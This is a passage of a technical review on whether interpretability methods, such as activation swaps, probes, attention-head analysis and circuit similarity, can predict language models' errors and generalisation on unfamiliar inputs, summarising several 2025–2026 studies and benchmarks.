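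When Park fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, including the distance task made the errors in the new cities' decoded locations nearly ten times as large. A model that had the same cities from the start of training placed them as accurately as any others, so their Atlantic location did not cause the errors. Park's experiment doesn't directly explain the results of Vafa and colleagues, because it adds new places to a map and they asked for new facts about familiar states. But it shows that a model with a suitable map can still fail to extend what it learns in fine-tuning.

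Editing a model's internal board after fine-tuning could help locate such a failure. An experimenter could fine-tune an Othello model to say which colour has more discs, then change enough discs on its internal board to reverse the correct answer. If the model's predicted moves follow the edited board but its answer about the discs doesn't, the model still uses the board to predict moves but learned during fine-tuning to base the answer on something else.

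## Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from internal evidence

Detour and adaptation tests reveal a failure only after it has happened, and only if the experimenter knows the right answer. If interventions on familiar inputs show how a model works out its answers, researchers might be able to predict its failures on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on single answers, mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

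### Checking the variables behind an answer

The method starts from a small algorithm that the model might be using. One task, PriceTag, asks whether a price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both hold. Earlier research had proposed an algorithm for each of the tasks. Huang and colleagues then used DAS to find directions in the residual stream that carry the intermediate results. If *P* projects activations onto those directions, a swap between prompts A and B gives

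h_swapped = h_A − P·h_A + P·h_B

The model then continues with prompt A but with B's intermediate result. The search used only familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly.

The researchers judge the answer to a new prompt by inserting the model's intermediate result from that prompt into many of these familiar prompts, a method they call *counterfactual simulation*. Suppose the new prompt gives prices in an unusual currency and the model answers "yes". Its record of the lower-limit check should then indicate that the price is high enough. Inserting that record into a dollar prompt where the price is too low should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The answer's score is the share of swaps that give the expected result. If many swaps fail, the model probably didn't reach its "yes" in the usual way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

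A cheaper method, *value probing*, trains a linear probe for the intermediate result on familiar prompts. The score for a new prompt is the probe's highest probability for any value:

score = max over values *v* of p(v | activations)

A low score suggests that the activations lie between the values the probe knows.

In principle, neither method needs the right answer to the new prompt. But in the task with two named people, such as Mary and John, Huang and colleagues allow the expected result of a swap to come from either the model's answer or the new prompt. Anyone who can read the expected result from the prompt can also work out the right name, so using the prompt would be easier than making a real forecast.

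Both methods also read the model's activations while it processes the unfamiliar prompt, using what was learned from the familiar prompts about where to look and what to expect there.

### Scores on familiar and changed prompts

Besides PriceTag and the task with two names, the model had to name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from. For each task, the researchers chose two changes to the prompts that lowered the model's accuracy but left the correct method the same. "Unfamiliar" here means unlike the prompts used to find the variables, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the model saw in training.

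They compared their methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a probe of the last prompt token trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC-ROC measures only the ranking, a user can't infer from a high score how many answers will be wrong or what threshold should trigger an alarm.

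On familiar prompts, causal knowledge gave no general advantage. The swap test scored 0.999 on names, compared with 0.935 for confidence. But the ordinary probe did better than the swap test on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and on Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919), and confidence did slightly better on the exam questions.

The swap test performed best on eight of the ten changed sets of prompts. The table shows six of the changes. The confidence column gives the best result of four versions, which makes that method look better than it would in practice, because nobody would know beforehand which version to use.

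| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Two example cities from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
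| Longer Harry Potter passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The city task shows most clearly when the internal check is useful. When the two example cities in the prompt were in Vietnam, the model still answered 89% of questions correctly, and the best confidence score (0.933) did about as well as the swap test (0.932). When the example cities were in Suriname, the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while the swap test stayed at 0.931.

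Some activations in earlier layers had a strong causal effect in the swap experiment on familiar prompts but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the intermediate results in these activations whether its final answer is right or wrong. An experimenter who looked only at the effect of an edit could not tell these activations from more informative ones.

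The method also depends on starting with a good algorithm. The algorithm for the exam questions describes how the model selects one of the options but includes nothing about law or algebra, which may be why the swap test helped less there.

### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs without using any such inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A string is properly nested if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. "(())" meets both conditions, while "))((" meets only the first.

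Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could classify them all correctly by counting brackets, without learning about nesting. The test strings had equal numbers but were badly nested, so a model that counts should accept them and a model that checks nesting should reject them.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but 66 of them accepted every test string and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18, all with one layer, judged the test strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have given wrong answers there. An unfamiliar input can evidently bring out a rule that a model doesn't follow on familiar ones, which makes forecasts based on familiar inputs less reliable.

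Li and colleagues then looked at how strongly the final token attended to each bracket in familiar strings. Some attention heads separated the positions where closing brackets so far outnumbered opening ones from all the others. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings, and 68% of those that rejected most of the test strings had a hierarchical head.

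The forecasts were also tested on models not used to fit the predictor. The AUC-ROC here is the chance that the predictor ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

| Evidence used | New models, known training settings | New models, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

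The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When these settings were known, the best forecast did not require looking inside the models. The attention patterns were useful when the new models had a combination of layer count and weight decay that was missing from the predictor's data.

The second task was to turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first helper verb or the main clause's helper verb to the front, since these were the same word in the training sentences. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving the main clause's helper verb gives the right question.

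Of 79 models that differed essentially only in their random seeds, 59 had an early attention head that attended to the main helper verb in familiar sentences. The presence of this head predicted hierarchical generalisation with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models generalised hierarchically, so predicting that outcome for every model would be right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head. The head therefore had modest predictive value, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out models.

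### Patterns that predict a rule without supporting it

To test whether the bracket models needed these attention patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head. *Violation-detecting* heads consistently attend more to violations, while *sign-matching* heads do so only when the final bracket is itself a violation, which never happens in the test strings.

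Flattening attention made models with violation-detecting heads reject fewer test strings, as expected if those heads help check nesting. But models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so their attention pattern had apparently been suppressing the rule it predicted. Flattening one head at a time or replacing each pattern with its average gave the same contrast.

For this comparison, however, the researchers had sorted the heads by their attention on the test strings. When they sorted the heads by attention on familiar strings, as the forecast does, flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. The suppression is therefore good evidence that a pattern can accompany a rule without supporting it, but it doesn't show that the heads used in the forecast generally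 worked against the rule.

In the question models, ablating the heads changed hierarchical behaviour by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore call the opposite effects in the bracket models an existence proof rather than a general result.

Ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to the bracket models' behaviour on unfamiliar ones. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of 0.24. Perhaps other parts of the network compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

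### Single answers and whole models

I don't think the two studies conflict, because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues need a signal that separates right from wrong answers within one network. When the prompt changes, a feature that the model uses to compute the answer is more likely to remain informative than one that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts, although the early layers show that this isn't guaranteed.

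Li and colleagues need a feature that distinguishes one network from another. A hierarchical head can serve this purpose if training tends to produce it together with the nesting rule, even if the head is only a by-product. They compare this with genetics, where red hair is linked to a different tolerance for painkillers. But the link may hold only among models trained in similar ways, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new settings is consistent with that. Such a link is also of little help to someone with one large model and no similar models to compare it with.

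One could test this explanation on the bracket models. Sign-matching heads should help identify models that follow the nesting rule, but should be worse than violation-detecting heads at predicting which strings a particular model will get wrong. If both kinds of head predicted individual errors equally well, causal role would matter less than I have suggested.

### What a sound forecast needs

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form for "doctor". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would be a bias, or for "male", which would not. Both readings fit all the familiar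 sentences and every intervention on them. But if a new sentence says the doctor is a woman, only the first reading predicts that the neuron will still push the system towards the masculine form.

A sound forecast needs a rule stated beforehand, a prediction that follows from it for a new kind of input, a rival explanation that predicts something else, and a score on cases that weren't used to find the rule. The MetaOthello model that commits early to Classic rules could be tested this way. An experimenter could give it a long move list that is legal in both Classic and DelFlank, followed by a move that only DelFlank allows. If the model can no longer recover the DelFlank board, many of its next predictions should be illegal in DelFlank. If it can rebuild the board from the move list once that move identifies the game, its predictions should mostly be legal.

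It also helps to set the pass mark before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a preset numerical threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

Researchers agree less about whether the rule has to be causal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that causal inference helps specify when success on a measurable proxy should carry over to new cases. Li and colleagues consider a pattern that forecasts well useful whatever its causal role. Their results partly support the causal view, however, since the correlation alone did not show how much the forecast would weaken under new training settings. Lee and colleagues rate attention analysis as failing all three of their standards, including prediction, but the bracket and question models are counterexamples to the verdict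 on prediction.

### Rivals and held-out cases

A forecast from internal evidence can look less impressive when compared with one made without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models, each with a hidden decision rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A separate language model received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

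When the models had no training in explaining themselves, predictions based on the ten decisions alone were 75.0% accurate. Adding gradients, which estimate how much small changes in each fact would affect the decision, raised accuracy to 77.9%, and a related method called relevance patching raised it to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and two other tools gave between 73.3% and 74.9%. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation gave 81.8%, more than any internal tool.

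Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods tracked which facts mattered to the decision, while the results from most of the other tools mainly reflected which fact was being examined. This agrees with Huang and colleagues about predictions for a single model. However, the held-out cases were of the same kind as the ten examples, so the benchmark tests whether internal evidence improves predictions, but not whether it would still do so under different conditions.

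Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did change the conditions. They ranked 48 image classifiers by how well each would handle an unseen style, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each class of object, they extracted a *circuit*, the part of the network that produces that classification, and compared circuits between the familiar styles:

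score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

The ranking correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 0.73 for a ranking by accuracy on familiar images. But the published comparison doesn't include prediction from training settings alone, which did so well on brackets. The classifiers came from four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation, and their scores clustered by training method, so prediction from those settings might do well here too. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that a high score is not evidence that any single prediction is correct.

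The choice of baseline also matters for error prediction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses extra training to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, then predicts the original model's errors from how strongly that circuit favours one answer. The median AUC-ROC is 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary circuit of the same size. The original model's own preference would score 1, because it defines which answers count as errors. The result therefore shows how much of the model's decision the small circuit captures, but not that the circuit can flag errors the output can't.

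*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding test so far, a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed on altered versions, such as ones with different numbers. Entrants may use the model's activations, weights and output probabilities. The hidden test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases.

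In preliminary tests on one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A classifier based on internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may be no better than guessing. According to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge website, submissions closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop is on 11 December.

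*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring the size of the smallest intervention that changes the model's answer, which would suit such a comparison. If a small intervention can change the answer, the model may also fail when the numbers in the problem change. The measure would have to beat the 69% from confidence signals to justify the extra work of intervening.
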